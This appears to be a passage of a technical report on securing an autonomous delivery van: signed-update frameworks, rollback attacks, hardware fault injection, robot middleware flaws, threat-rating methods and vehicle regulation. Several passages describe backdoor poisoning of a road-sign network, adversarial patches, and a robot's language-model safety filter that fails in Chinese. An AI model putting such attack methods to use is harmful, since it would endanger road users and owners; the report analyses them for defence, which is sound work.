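Uptane uses two repositories: the Image repository, which stores the update files and information about them, and the Director repository, which selects the files each vehicle should install. According to its deployment guidance, people should manage the Image repository and keep its most important keys offline, while the Director needs online keys because it responds to vehicles automatically. The design assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, but not both.

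Each repository divides signing among four roles. The table includes Uptane's example signing thresholds for the Image repository.

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | Each file's name, size and hash | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The current version of each Targets record | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available | 1 of 2 |

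Every signed record has a version number and an expiry date. The Root record might be valid for a year and the Director's other records for only a day. If an attacker steals a key for one of the lower roles, the holders of the Root keys can revoke it and name a replacement.

The van's main computer, which Uptane calls the Primary, has to perform a full check, verifying the records from both repositories and confirming that they describe the same files. A less powerful computer, such as a controller inside a camera, may perform a partial check of only the time and the Director's Targets record. An attacker who has the key for that record and can send messages on the vehicle's internal network could make such a computer install malicious software. Uptane also warns that these computers have no truly secure way to replace a stolen key by radio.

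### One attempted rollback

Suppose release 41 of the van's detector misses cyclists beside a certain printed pattern, and release 42 fixes the problem. An attacker wants the van to reinstall release 41, which is a genuine file with a valid signature. The van should accept an update only if

$$v_{\text{new}} \ge v_{\text{old}}, \qquad c_{\text{new}} \ge c_{\text{old}}, \qquad t_{\text{now}} < t_{\text{expiry}}$$

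where $v$ is the version number of a signed record, $c$ is a release counter attached to the weights, and $t$ is time.

First, the attacker intercepts the radio link and replays the records that came with release 41. The Director's old Timestamp record has version number 300, but the van has already accepted number 307. The van discards the record, ends the update attempt without examining the weights, and reports a possible rollback.

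The attacker then breaks into the Director and uses its online keys to sign new records, with Timestamp number 308, instructing the van to install release 41. These records pass the version check, but the main computer rejects the weights because their release counter is 41, lower than the stored value of 42. If the attacker writes 43 in the Director's record, that record no longer matches the Image repository's record, which the attacker can't alter without the offline keys.

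A computer that performs only the partial check could still accept the false counter, because it does not check the Image repository. But the main computer would not pass the file on, so the attacker would need another way onto the van's internal network. The operator should therefore keep detector weights on a computer that performs the full check.

Uptane recommends the release counter but does not require it, so the operator has to confirm that its update product uses one. The operator also has to protect the stored values $v_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{old}}$, because an attacker who can reset them through a maintenance port can make release 41 look new.

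Sometimes the operator will want to return to an earlier release, for instance after discovering that release 42 is poisoned. Uptane describes one way to allow this, never increasing the counters, but that removes the protection against an attacker who controls the Director. A safer method for the van is to publish the old weights as release 43, with a new counter value and fresh signatures from the holders of the offline keys.

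### Withheld and mismatched updates

In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps a van on flawed software without forging anything, by repeatedly sending it an old but validly signed message that no update is available. If the Director's records expire after a day, the attack works for at most a day. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests in which freeze attacks became feasible when an implementation omitted the expiry check.

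Expiry dates depend on a trustworthy clock. If an attacker sets the van's clock back, expired records look valid, and if they set it forward, valid records look expired. Uptane advises against taking the time from GPS because spoofing is common, so the van's onboard satellite receiver is a poor time source.

An attacker can also block the radio link. Signatures don't prevent this, but the van can detect that its records have expired. If expired records stopped the van from driving, anyone with a radio jammer could halt deliveries. The van could instead keep running its current software for a fixed period, alert the operator when it next has a connection, and download the update over a cable at the depot.

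Genuine files from different releases can also be incompatible. For example, the weights in release 42 may depend on a new lens correction that is missing from release 41's configuration file, so using the two together could make the van miscalculate the positions of objects. The Snapshot record helps the van reject combinations of records that the repository never published together. However, an attacker who controls the Director's online keys may still be able to instruct different computers to install incompatible files.

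The operator can reduce this risk by packing the weights, map and configuration for each computer into one file. Before each trip, the computers can check their versions against a signed list of permitted combinations. If the combination isn't on the list, the van should restore the last complete set that matched, provided that set has no known security flaw.

### Formal analysis of update systems

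Researchers have used software to search models of these systems for attacks. The most extensive analysis of Uptane, *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024), checked eight security properties against nine kinds of attacker, mainly for computers that perform only the partial check. The software finished checking 69 of the 72 combinations of property and attacker, and proved that 14 of them allow no attack in the model.

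The analysis found all five previously known flaws and six new ones, which could stop a vehicle from installing updates or make it install the wrong ones. The framework's standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification. The latest release that Uptane lists, version 2.1.0 from June 2023, predates the analysis. The van's operator should ask the supplier how its product handles the six new flaws.

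Hagen and colleagues analysed another design, UniSUF, which creates a separate package for each vehicle. They proved that several properties, including the authenticity of the software, hold against an attacker who controls all communication. But they assumed that the attacker can delay messages only for a limited time, so their analysis doesn't cover an attacker who withholds updates indefinitely. They argued that every update attempt eventually ends, but did not prove it mechanically.

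### Hardware and debug access

Engineers use debug ports to inspect and control a chip during development, and workshops use diagnostic and programming tools to repair vehicles. If either is left unprotected, an attacker can use it to read or replace software without going through the update system. Uptane does not cover physical tampering or the security of workshop programming, so the threat model needs separate entries for them.

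*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, October 2026) reviews ten published attacks on automotive parts, dating from 2008 to 2025. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Two of these used an accessible interface, and the other five used fault injection, a brief electrical or electromagnetic disturbance that makes a chip skip or corrupt a step. If that step rejects software with a bad signature, the chip may run the software anyway.

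In one of these attacks, from 2023, researchers disturbed the signature check on gateway computers from two manufacturers and gained control without modifying the hardware. Four of the ten studies included an attack on a cryptographic calculation, such as working out a key from a chip's power use. Breier and Hou chose the ten studies by hand, and all ten reported successful attacks, so the seven-in-ten figure does not measure how often each method works or how often criminals use it.

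Eight of the ten attacks exposed a secret or firmware shared by many units, or defeated a check that other protections depended on. Such attacks are the greater danger for a fleet. An attacker can buy a van's computer from a scrapyard and study it for months, and if all the vans share a key, that key would then work against every van. If each van had its own key, the same effort would expose only the scrapped van's key.

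Breier and Hou recommend that manufacturers list every key, note whether units share it, list every decision to permit booting, updating or debugging, and verify that debug ports are closed on production units. These steps cost little compared with laboratory testing. They also don't accept a supplier's description of a countermeasure as evidence that it works, because some protections have failed when researchers tested them.

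Secure boot is the usual defence against altered software on the vehicle. At each start, a small trusted program checks the signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. To protect the detector, this chain has to include its weights and configuration files, since an attacker could still change them if the chain checked only the operating system.

Secure boot also needs maintenance. According to heise online's *Bootloader U-Boot*, researchers found six flaws in U-Boot, a widely used program for starting embedded computers. An attacker who could alter certain parts of the stored file system could use the flaws to bypass the secure boot check and run other code. Patches are available, but each device's maker or operator has to install them.

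### Ten weaknesses in a robot dog

Robots have many of the same problems. In December 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined the Unitree Go2, a relatively cheap four-legged robot for research, inspection and home use. They tested its wireless connections, phone app, cloud service, conversational AI and hardware, and reported ten weaknesses:

| Part of the system | Classes of weakness | Number |
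|---|---|---|
| Wireless setup and network | A key shared by all units, a predictable handshake, exposed Wi-Fi passwords, missing server checks, a weak default login | 5 |
| App, cloud and conversation | An unprotected command relay, two flaws in ownership checks, safety filters that work in English but not Chinese | 4 |
| Maintenance port | Unrestricted reading and rewriting of firmware | 1 |

Only the language filter weakness concerns the AI model. An attacker could use several of the other weaknesses to take control of the robot without deceiving its perception or its language model. The paper is inconsistent about the fifth weakness. Its summary of the findings mentions a fallback to outdated Wi-Fi encryption, but the detailed account describes a default password for remote login.

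Huang and colleagues call all ten weaknesses previously undocumented, but other researchers had disclosed flaws in the Go2's Bluetooth setup process in September 2025. They had first contacted Unitree in May and stopped receiving answers in July (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*). On 29 September, Unitree said it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update (Pandaily, *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, 2025). Earlier that year, Unitree had said that a backdoor in an older product did not affect newer models such as the Go2 (Axios, *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025).

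The December paper mentions no contact with Unitree, and the company doesn't appear to have replied to it publicly, so the status of the ten weaknesses is uncertain. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products as of 26 February 2026. An attacker could alter a firmware update and the robot would still trust it. At that time, there was no publicly documented way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme has since disclosed two ways to gain full control of another Unitree robot.

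The Unitree firmware flaw shows why encryption can't replace signatures. Unitree encrypted its updates, but attackers could obtain the key material. Anyone with a shared encryption key can create a package that the robot will decrypt. With signatures, the robot holds only a public key, and an attacker who extracts it can't use it to sign new software.

### Messages between onboard programs

Robots can have the same weakness as the vehicle in Ma's example, whose internal message channel accepted messages from any program. The weakness is in the middleware, which connects the hardware and drivers to perception and planning in the layered architecture that Feng and colleagues describe.

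ROS 2, a common framework for building robots, usually sends messages through a standard called DDS. By default, ROS 2 doesn't authenticate programs or their messages. A program that can reach the network and uses the same domain number as the robot can normally read and publish on any channel. The domain number keeps separate robots from interfering with each other but offers no security.

ROS 2's security options give each program a certificate that proves its identity and signed permissions that set which channels it may read or write. The options can also encrypt messages and detect changes to them. Developers have to turn these options on and choose the strict setting, because the permissive setting still lets a program without credentials start unprotected. In the van, the detector could publish the list of objects, while the logging program could only read it.

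The Go2 had a flaw of this kind. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) reports that several versions of its firmware lacked DDS authentication on a channel for programming the robot. Someone on the same network could send code that the robot kept through restarts and ran with full privileges when its user pressed a particular button on the controller.

Authentication has the same limit here as it does for updates. If an attacker takes over the detector program, the false objects it reports will carry valid credentials, so the planner still needs an independent check such as lidar.

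### The costs of secure boot, keys and recovery

Secure boot adds time to each start. If the van's computer hashes one gigabyte per second, checking five gigabytes of weights takes five seconds. The factory also has to install the right public key in every computer, often in memory that nobody can change later. If the operator loses the matching private key, it may be unable to update the boot software on those vans. Anyone who steals the key can approve altered boot software.

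Requiring several signatures reduces both risks. If an attacker has an independent probability $p$ of stealing each of $m$ keys and needs $n$ of them, the chance of success is

$$P = \sum_{i=n}^{m} \binom{m}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{m-i}$$

If $p$ is 5%, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to sign an update when one key is enough, but only about a 0.05% chance when three of four keys are required. If the operator has the same 5% chance of losing each of the four keys, it has only about a 1.4% chance of losing two or more and being unable to sign. These figures assume that each key is stolen or lost independently of the others, which is not true if all four are in the same safe.

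Approving releases with offline keys takes staff time. Uptane is designed for an Image repository that changes every two weeks or every month, but the van's operator releases new weights every week. Three people would have to approve 52 releases a year, and the operator may be tempted to put their keys online to save effort. An intruder on the server could then sign a release immediately, so releasing weights less often may be the better compromise.

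The cost of Uptane depends on what the manufacturer already has, so its guidance gives no overall price. Including the framework from the start should add little cost, but fitting it to an existing update system can be expensive. The guidance also warns that companies may be tempted to save money by skipping key replacement, one of the framework's most important protections.

Recovering from an attack can take far more work than preventing one. After a serious key theft, Uptane recommends bringing vehicles in for inspection and a manual update, because without trusted hardware it is hard to confirm that a compromised computer has installed its replacement software. At one hour per van, a fleet of 30,000 vans, the number Neolix reports, would take one full-time technician about 17 years. The operator would also need an offline backup of the repository from before the intrusion, and enough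 spare computers to replace any that no longer start.

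## How are threats rated, and can the ratings be trusted?

The van's threat model has entries ranging from a sticker on a sign to a stolen signing key, and the operator can't treat them all at once. A TARA ranks them by risk value, so the ranking is only as reliable as the impact and feasibility ratings used to produce it. Analysts can usually agree on impact, since few would dispute that a collision with a cyclist is severe. Feasibility is much harder to rate, and for attacks on learned components the rating can depend more on the method used than on the attack.

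### How impact and feasibility combine

The example risk matrix in ISO/SAE 21434 gives these values for the two highest levels of impact:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Breier and Hou say that organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or higher. Under that policy, the operator doesn't have to do anything about an attack whose feasibility is rated very low. Even if the attack could kill someone, its risk value is only 2.

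Some analysts first merge the four categories of impact into one number. Benyahya and colleagues give a common formula:

$$I = 10(i_s + i_f) + i_o + i_p$$

The terms stand for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, and each is scored 0, 1, 10 or 100, from negligible to severe. The weights involve a value judgement, because a severe financial loss adds 1,000 to the total, as much as a death, while a severe operational failure, such as vans stranded across a city, adds only 100. This is another reason to keep the four categories separate.

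### Three ways to rate feasibility

An annex to the standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility.

The **attack-vector method** rates an attack only by how the attacker reaches the component. It rates network attacks as high, attacks from an adjacent position (such as within radio range) as medium, attacks that need local access to the system as low, and attacks that need physical access as very low.

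The **CVSS method** borrows part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to score software flaws. It calculates exploitability as

$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

where $V$ depends on the attack vector, $C$ on the attack's complexity, $P$ on the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and $U$ on whether a user has to do something. Each takes its value from a fixed list, with higher numbers for easier attacks. A result of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. For physical access $V$ is 0.20, so even if everything else is as easy as possible,

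$$E \le 8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.91$$

The maximum is 2.52 for a local attack, 2.84 for an adjacent one and 3.89 for one over a network.

The **attack-potential method** adds up points for the effort an attack requires. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
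| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0–13 points means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

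### One patch on a stop sign

Suppose an attacker puts a printed pattern on a stop sign so that the van drives into a junction without stopping. The damage scenario is a collision with a cyclist, which is severe.

If the analyst counts this as a physical attack, the attack-vector and CVSS methods both give very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. In the CVSS method, the attacker needs no account on the van and no help from a user, so $E$ is 0.91 if the attack is simple and 0.52 if it is complex.

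The attack-potential method gives different ratings for different attackers. In the table, the first attacker designs the patch using confidential information about the van's detector, while the follower downloads a pattern that someone else published. The factor levels are illustrative, not measured.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
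| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 31, very low | 5, high |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

Small changes in the assumptions can also change the rating substantially. If the first attacker can design the patch on a public detector, the points for inside knowledge disappear and the total falls to 24, which is rated low. If the work then takes one month instead of six, the points for elapsed time drop from 17 to 4, which brings the total to 11 and moves the rating straight from low to high.

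None of the five factors directly measures how likely the patch is to work. A published pattern may do nothing to the van's detector, just as most sign patches tested on commercial cars had no effect. An analyst can allow for this by adding time for repeated attempts, as Breier and Hou do for unreliable hardware attacks. If the pattern works only in rare light or at an unusual angle, the window of opportunity might be rated difficult. The follower's total would then be 14, or medium feasibility. The operator can replace some of this guesswork by testing published patterns on the van.

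### Does a roadside sign count as physical access?

The attack vector categories suit computers that people connect to, log in to or open up, and a patch on a road sign fits none of them well. It could be called physical because somebody has to go to the junction and handle an object there. The attack also affects only the vans that pass that sign.

"Adjacent" is arguably the better label, because the attacker never touches the van. The altered image reaches the camera from a distance, much as a false radio message reaches an antenna. The label also suits an attacker who aims a laser at the lidar from beside the road.

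With that label, the attack-vector method gives medium feasibility, and the risk value rises from 2 to 4. Under the CVSS method, $E$ becomes 2.84 for a simple attack and 1.62 for a complex one, both above the limit for very low feasibility. An operator who acts on risk values of 3 or more would therefore ignore the patch under the other label but have to treat it under this one, at least with the attack-vector method.

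Breier and Hou limit their analysis to attacks on hardware and say that sensor spoofing needs a separate interpretation of feasibility. Until there is an agreed interpretation, the van's operator should write down which label it uses for the space around the vehicle and apply it to every sensor entry. The attack-potential method is better still for these entries because it has no such label.

### First attackers, followers and spare parts

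The limit on ratings for physical attacks is a problem even where the label is clearly right. Breier and Hou point out that the attack-vector and CVSS methods give an open debug port that exposes a key shared by the whole fleet the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. Yet attackers can get physical access when people leave vehicles unattended, take them to workshops, resell them or strip them for parts. In Breier and Hou's example of a hypothetical gateway computer, which passes messages between a vehicle's networks, both methods gave all seven physical attack paths a risk value of 1 or 2, including the path through an open debug port to a shared secret. A company that acts only on risk values of 3 or higher would have left the port open.

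The attack-potential method doesn't have this limit, but its result depends heavily on the assumed attacker. Breier and Hou rated one hardware attack, an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip its check of new software, for four attackers:

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| Follower who owns the vehicle or has bought a spare unit | 11 | High |
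| Follower working in a repair shop | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with brief access to someone else's vehicle | 21 | Low |

The chip and its defences are the same in every row. With a major impact, the risk value would range from 1 to 4.

To make such ratings more consistent, Breier and Hou propose rating a hardware attack for someone repeating a known method, unless evidence shows that each new vehicle would require the original research again. They reason that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for somebody to publish the method. They also assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has, and they give no credit for a component's resistance until a supplier or tester has produced evidence of it.

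Smart-card evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction, but an analyst can record both ratings, as in the table for the stop-sign patch. The first applies while the attack is unknown, and the second shows how easy the attack could become after it is published.

Under the no-credit rule, the operator would have to give many published attacks on perception a high feasibility rating until it had tested them. The van's list could fill up with 5s and no longer help set priorities. Breier and Hou also offer a way to compare attack paths. One path "dominates" another if it can cause all the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The operator should deal with the dominating path first, because fixing only the other would not lower the risk.

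An easier attack is to put a bag over the stop sign. This takes a layman a few minutes with standard equipment, for a total of 1 point, and the van still misses the sign. A filter that recognises adversarial patches wouldn't stop this attack. A stored map of permanent signs protects against both the bag and the patch, so it should come first. The same argument doesn't apply to a pattern that hides a pedestrian, because an attacker couldn't cover a pedestrian with a bag unnoticed.

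The comparison also shows that the five factors leave out the attacker's chance of getting caught. A bag over a stop sign is conspicuous, and a passer-by might remove it within minutes, whereas a patch may pass for graffiti and stay for weeks.

Analysts also disagree about the factors themselves. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers, Greiner and colleagues, who found that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Benyahya and colleagues similarly object that existing methods depend heavily on expert judgement but include no measure of how objective that judgement is. Breier and Hou have not tested whether separate teams would agree under their own rules. The van's operator could test this on a small scale by having two analysts rate the same ten entries independently. Where the ratings differ, comparing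 the five factor levels would show which assumption caused the difference.

### Why effort against a learned model resists a single number

Instead of asking experts to estimate effort, Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure it. Breier also co-wrote the paper on hardware attacks. They planted a backdoor in a small network that recognises German road signs, poisoning half of its training data, and recorded four results:

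| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack steps | 21 |
| Time, including training | 1,037 seconds |
| Computing resources | 9% of the processor and 8,138 MB of graphics memory |
| Extent of damage | 4.62 |

They concluded that they could not combine the first three measures into one value for effort, because steps, seconds and megabytes have no common unit. They also had no comparable measurements of other attacks, so they could not say whether 21 steps is a lot. The number of steps depends partly on how finely someone divides the work.

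The attack-potential method produces a single number by fixing in advance how many points each factor is worth. For instance, specialised equipment scores 4 points, the same as an elapsed time of up to a month. These values might suit attacks on chips, where evaluators have long experience, but Schröder and Breier's results give no basis for setting them for attacks on learned models.

Their four measures also leave out the difficulty of getting control of half of a company's training data, which would probably matter most to a real attacker. The seventeen minutes needed on a desktop computer are trivial by comparison.

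The damage figure is unreliable too. Schröder and Breier describe it as the sum of four losses, found by subtracting each of the poisoned network's scores from 1. The scores were 0.06 for accuracy, 0.02 for average precision, 0.02 for average recall and 0.01 for F1, which combines precision and recall. The sum is

$$0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89$$

and four such terms can never add up to more than 4, so 4.62 must be an error. Even the correct sum counts much of the same failure several times, because the four scores overlap. It is also only a model-level measure. Schröder and Breier call the risk critical, but they concede that without comparable data they can't present the risk plausibly.

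### Ranking attacks by what people might actually use

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) ranks physical attacks on perception on the premise that an attacker might care more about price and the chance of being seen than about success in a laboratory. The two researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorted the attacks into eight types. One attack they consider unlikely uses a laser set-up that costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and stands in plain view on the street.

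They define risk as the likelihood that someone will use an attack in real life, and calculate it as

$$\text{Risk}(A) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid R_i)$$

where $A$ is the attack and each $R_i$ is a property such as its cost. The best level for the attacker counts as 1, the middle one as 2/3 and the worst as 1/3.

| Attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
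| Adversarial patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Here, "printed image" means an ordinary picture, such as a poster of a person, which makes a vehicle brake. It comes first because anyone can print one and disguise it as an advertisement.

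The ranking is plausible, but the arithmetic behind it is weak. Chakraborty and Chen multiply the factors because, they argue, each affects the attacker's choice independently, but that doesn't justify the formula. Suppose several facts about an attack each make its use 90% likely. The formula gives 73% for three such facts and 48% for seven, so adding facts that favor the attack makes it look less likely. A score of 1 for the printed image would also mean that attackers are certain to use it. The scores therefore make sense only as an index for ranking, not as probabilities.

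The factors aren't independent in practice. Seven of the eight attacks have the same score for ease of deployment as for stealth, so multiplying the two largely counts one judgement twice. The patch scores 18 times as high as the laser with all three factors, but only 9 times as high without stealth.

Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that their values are subjective and that real ones would require a user study. Part of the ranking would change with different values. If the middle level counted as 0.5 instead of 0.67, camouflage would score 0.25 and drop below 3D objects, out of the top three. The categories are also broad. The 3D objects get the worst score for cost because 3D printing is expensive, but Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary cardboard can mislead a lidar. A cardboard object with the best value for cost would score 1, the same as the printed image.

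The score uses only three of the seven properties that Chakraborty and Chen identified. It leaves out the attacker's knowledge, the attack's effectiveness, its robustness to weather and light, and the level at which researchers tested it. Including these could put the laser above the patch, but only if they favoured it by a combined factor of more than 18, for example if the laser had the best value and the patch the worst on three of the four. Such a gap is plausible for effectiveness, because Sato and colleagues' laser had high success rates on a test road, while sign patches did poorly on commercial cars. The level of testing probably shouldn't count towards likelihood. It affects how much an analyst can trust the other values, but a thief is unlikely to choose a method because researchers tried it on a whole vehicle.

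The formula also omits impact, though a poster that makes the van brake and a laser that hides a pedestrian could cause very different harm. The van's operator could use the Irvine scores as a second estimate of feasibility, but would still have to combine them with impact to get a risk value. The scores do reveal a weakness in the attack-vector method, which gives a poster and a $10,000 laser the same very low rating if the analyst labels every roadside attack physical.

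Many of the inputs missing from the ratings are also missing from the research as a whole. In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) used qualitative measures of exposure and severity to review more than 170 papers on attacks, including adversarial inputs, backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying. They found a critical need for more realistic evaluations and a better balance of sensors, types of learning and assumptions about the attacker. They also called for more work on attacks during training, on whether attacks transfer between models, on whole systems and on defences.

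The gap on transfer directly affects the points, because the attacker needs confidential knowledge only if a patch does not transfer from a public detector. That knowledge is worth 7 points, which is more than the width of the medium or low band.

### What the records of flaws and incidents add

Vulnerability records are a partial check on these ratings. According to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, Basu, Staron and colleagues published a study in September 2026 of 413 automotive software flaws reported from January 2022 to September 2024. They took the reports from the US National Vulnerability Database and compared them with earlier research.

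The University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car* describes a shift in security flaws from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. External applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws and software built into the vehicle for 23.5%, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The external share had nearly tripled. The van's diagram so far concentrates on sensors, training and updates, and these findings are a reason to add the customer app and the dispatch servers.

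New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that about 45% of the flaws had a high severity score and another 16% a critical one, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cyber security agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That is equivalent to about 4% of the 413. The true share could be higher because the catalogue includes only known exploitation, but a severity score is a poor guide to how often attackers use a flaw.

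An attack can also have different outcomes on different systems despite having the same score. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) describes an attack on a communication protocol that researchers at Télécom SudParis ran against three vehicle software platforms. The attack took a service offline on Red Hat's and Tesla's platforms but failed on Android Automotive, probably because that platform varies its port numbers. The researchers ran the tests in software containers, without the vehicles' hardware protections, so results on real cars could differ.

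*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) finds a similar pattern in where vulnerabilities occur. Of the 649 it classifies, cloud platforms account for 245, in-car entertainment systems for 208 and electronic control units for only 46. Its table lists eight locations, with no separate one for cameras, lidar or learned models.

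Reports of actual incidents often mix demonstrations with crimes. In the best-known case, researchers remotely interfered with the driving of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 through its entertainment system, which led to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). The researchers proved that the attack path existed, but they were not criminals. In 2024, location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles was found to be accessible online, and New Atlas reports that the exposure ended before any known malicious use. NISCG (2026), the European Union's cooperation group on network security, cites research and recorded incidents together as evidence that hackers can take over vehicles remotely. An analyst should separate the two, because a demonstration supports a feasibility rating but doesn't show that anyone has a motive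 to repeat the attack.

These records are even less useful for checking the ratings of attacks on learned components. Vulnerability databases are organised around flaws in particular products, which a vendor can often fix with a new version. A detector's sensitivity to printed patterns is a general property of trained networks, so it may never get an entry. An attack on a vehicle or robot in service could also go unrecognised. If a van drove past a stop sign with a sticker on it, its log might record only a missed sign, as it would with dirt or glare. A low number of confirmed attacks would be weak evidence that nobody is attempting them.

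The van's operator can gather better evidence from its own fleet. The van could save the raw sensor data whenever the detector misses a mapped sign or the camera and lidar give conflicting results about a pedestrian. Staff could look for a pattern, a laser, or several failures at the same place, and send someone to inspect the sign before rain or a cleaning crew removes the evidence.

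## What do laws and standards require?

The maker of the delivery van must show an authority its cyber security risk assessment before selling the van in the European Union. No US federal rule requires this. The EU, the UK and Japan use type approval, in which an authority checks each type of vehicle before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government intervenes later, for instance through a recall.

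UN Regulations 155 (cyber security) and 156 (software updates) are the main security rules for type-approved vehicles. They bind only the countries that apply them. In the EU, Regulation 155 has covered all new cars, vans and trucks since July 2024.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with attacks over a vehicle type's whole life. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type and submits its risk assessment, mitigations and test results.

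UNECE requires an "exhaustive" assessment that covers the vehicle's critical elements, their interactions and any external systems. The assessment must consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". Part A lists about thirty groups of threats, including stolen keys, insider attacks and leftover debug ports. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out a listed threat, failed to protect the vehicle against a risk it had identified, or tested too little.

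After approval, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles on the road, keep the risk assessment current and deal with serious threats within a reasonable time. At least once a year, it must report new attacks and confirm that its mitigations still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the manufacturer may then lose its vehicle approvals too.

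These duties fall on the manufacturer, even though the van's operator trains the detector and sends the updates. If another company built the van, it would have to treat the operator as a supplier of model weights and manage the risks from those weights. But the operator is also the manufacturer's customer, and Regulation 155 does not define how to manage risks from customers. The UK raised this problem in an April 2026 presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. An attacker who broke into an operator's workstation could send unauthorised requests to its vehicles, so the UK proposed covering operators in Annex 5. A month later, Germany asked about the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

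UN Regulation 156 requires a similar certificate for managing software updates. The manufacturer must identify each software version, check that each update is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it, protect the update from tampering, and assess whether it affects anything the authority approved. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or to a safe state. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, names ISO 24089 in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as the standard closest to the regulation.

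These rules are hard to apply to weekly updates of model weights. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer has to notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's cyber security performance or the required documents. New weights leave the van's architecture unchanged but may make the detector easier to fool with an adversarial patch. The manufacturer therefore has to decide every week whether the update needs a notification, and the regulation gives no threshold for a learned component.

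### Where learned components fit in Annex 5

Annex 5 does not mention adversarial inputs or poisoned training data. The table matches attacks on the van with the closest Annex 5 entries and their listed mitigations.

| Attack | Nearest entry in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | Manipulating the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
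| Laser aimed at the lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls for systems with remote access |
| False satellite signal | Spoofed messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Contractor's employee changes labels | Staff abuse their privileges on a back-end server | Controls against insiders |
| Poisoned weights in a genuine update | Software manipulated before the update process | Secure update procedures |

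The mitigations for the first two attacks are of little use, because neither the sticker nor the laser involves access to the van's computers. The annex's recommendation to compare data from several sources is more helpful, but it appears under a different threat, tampering with monitoring systems.

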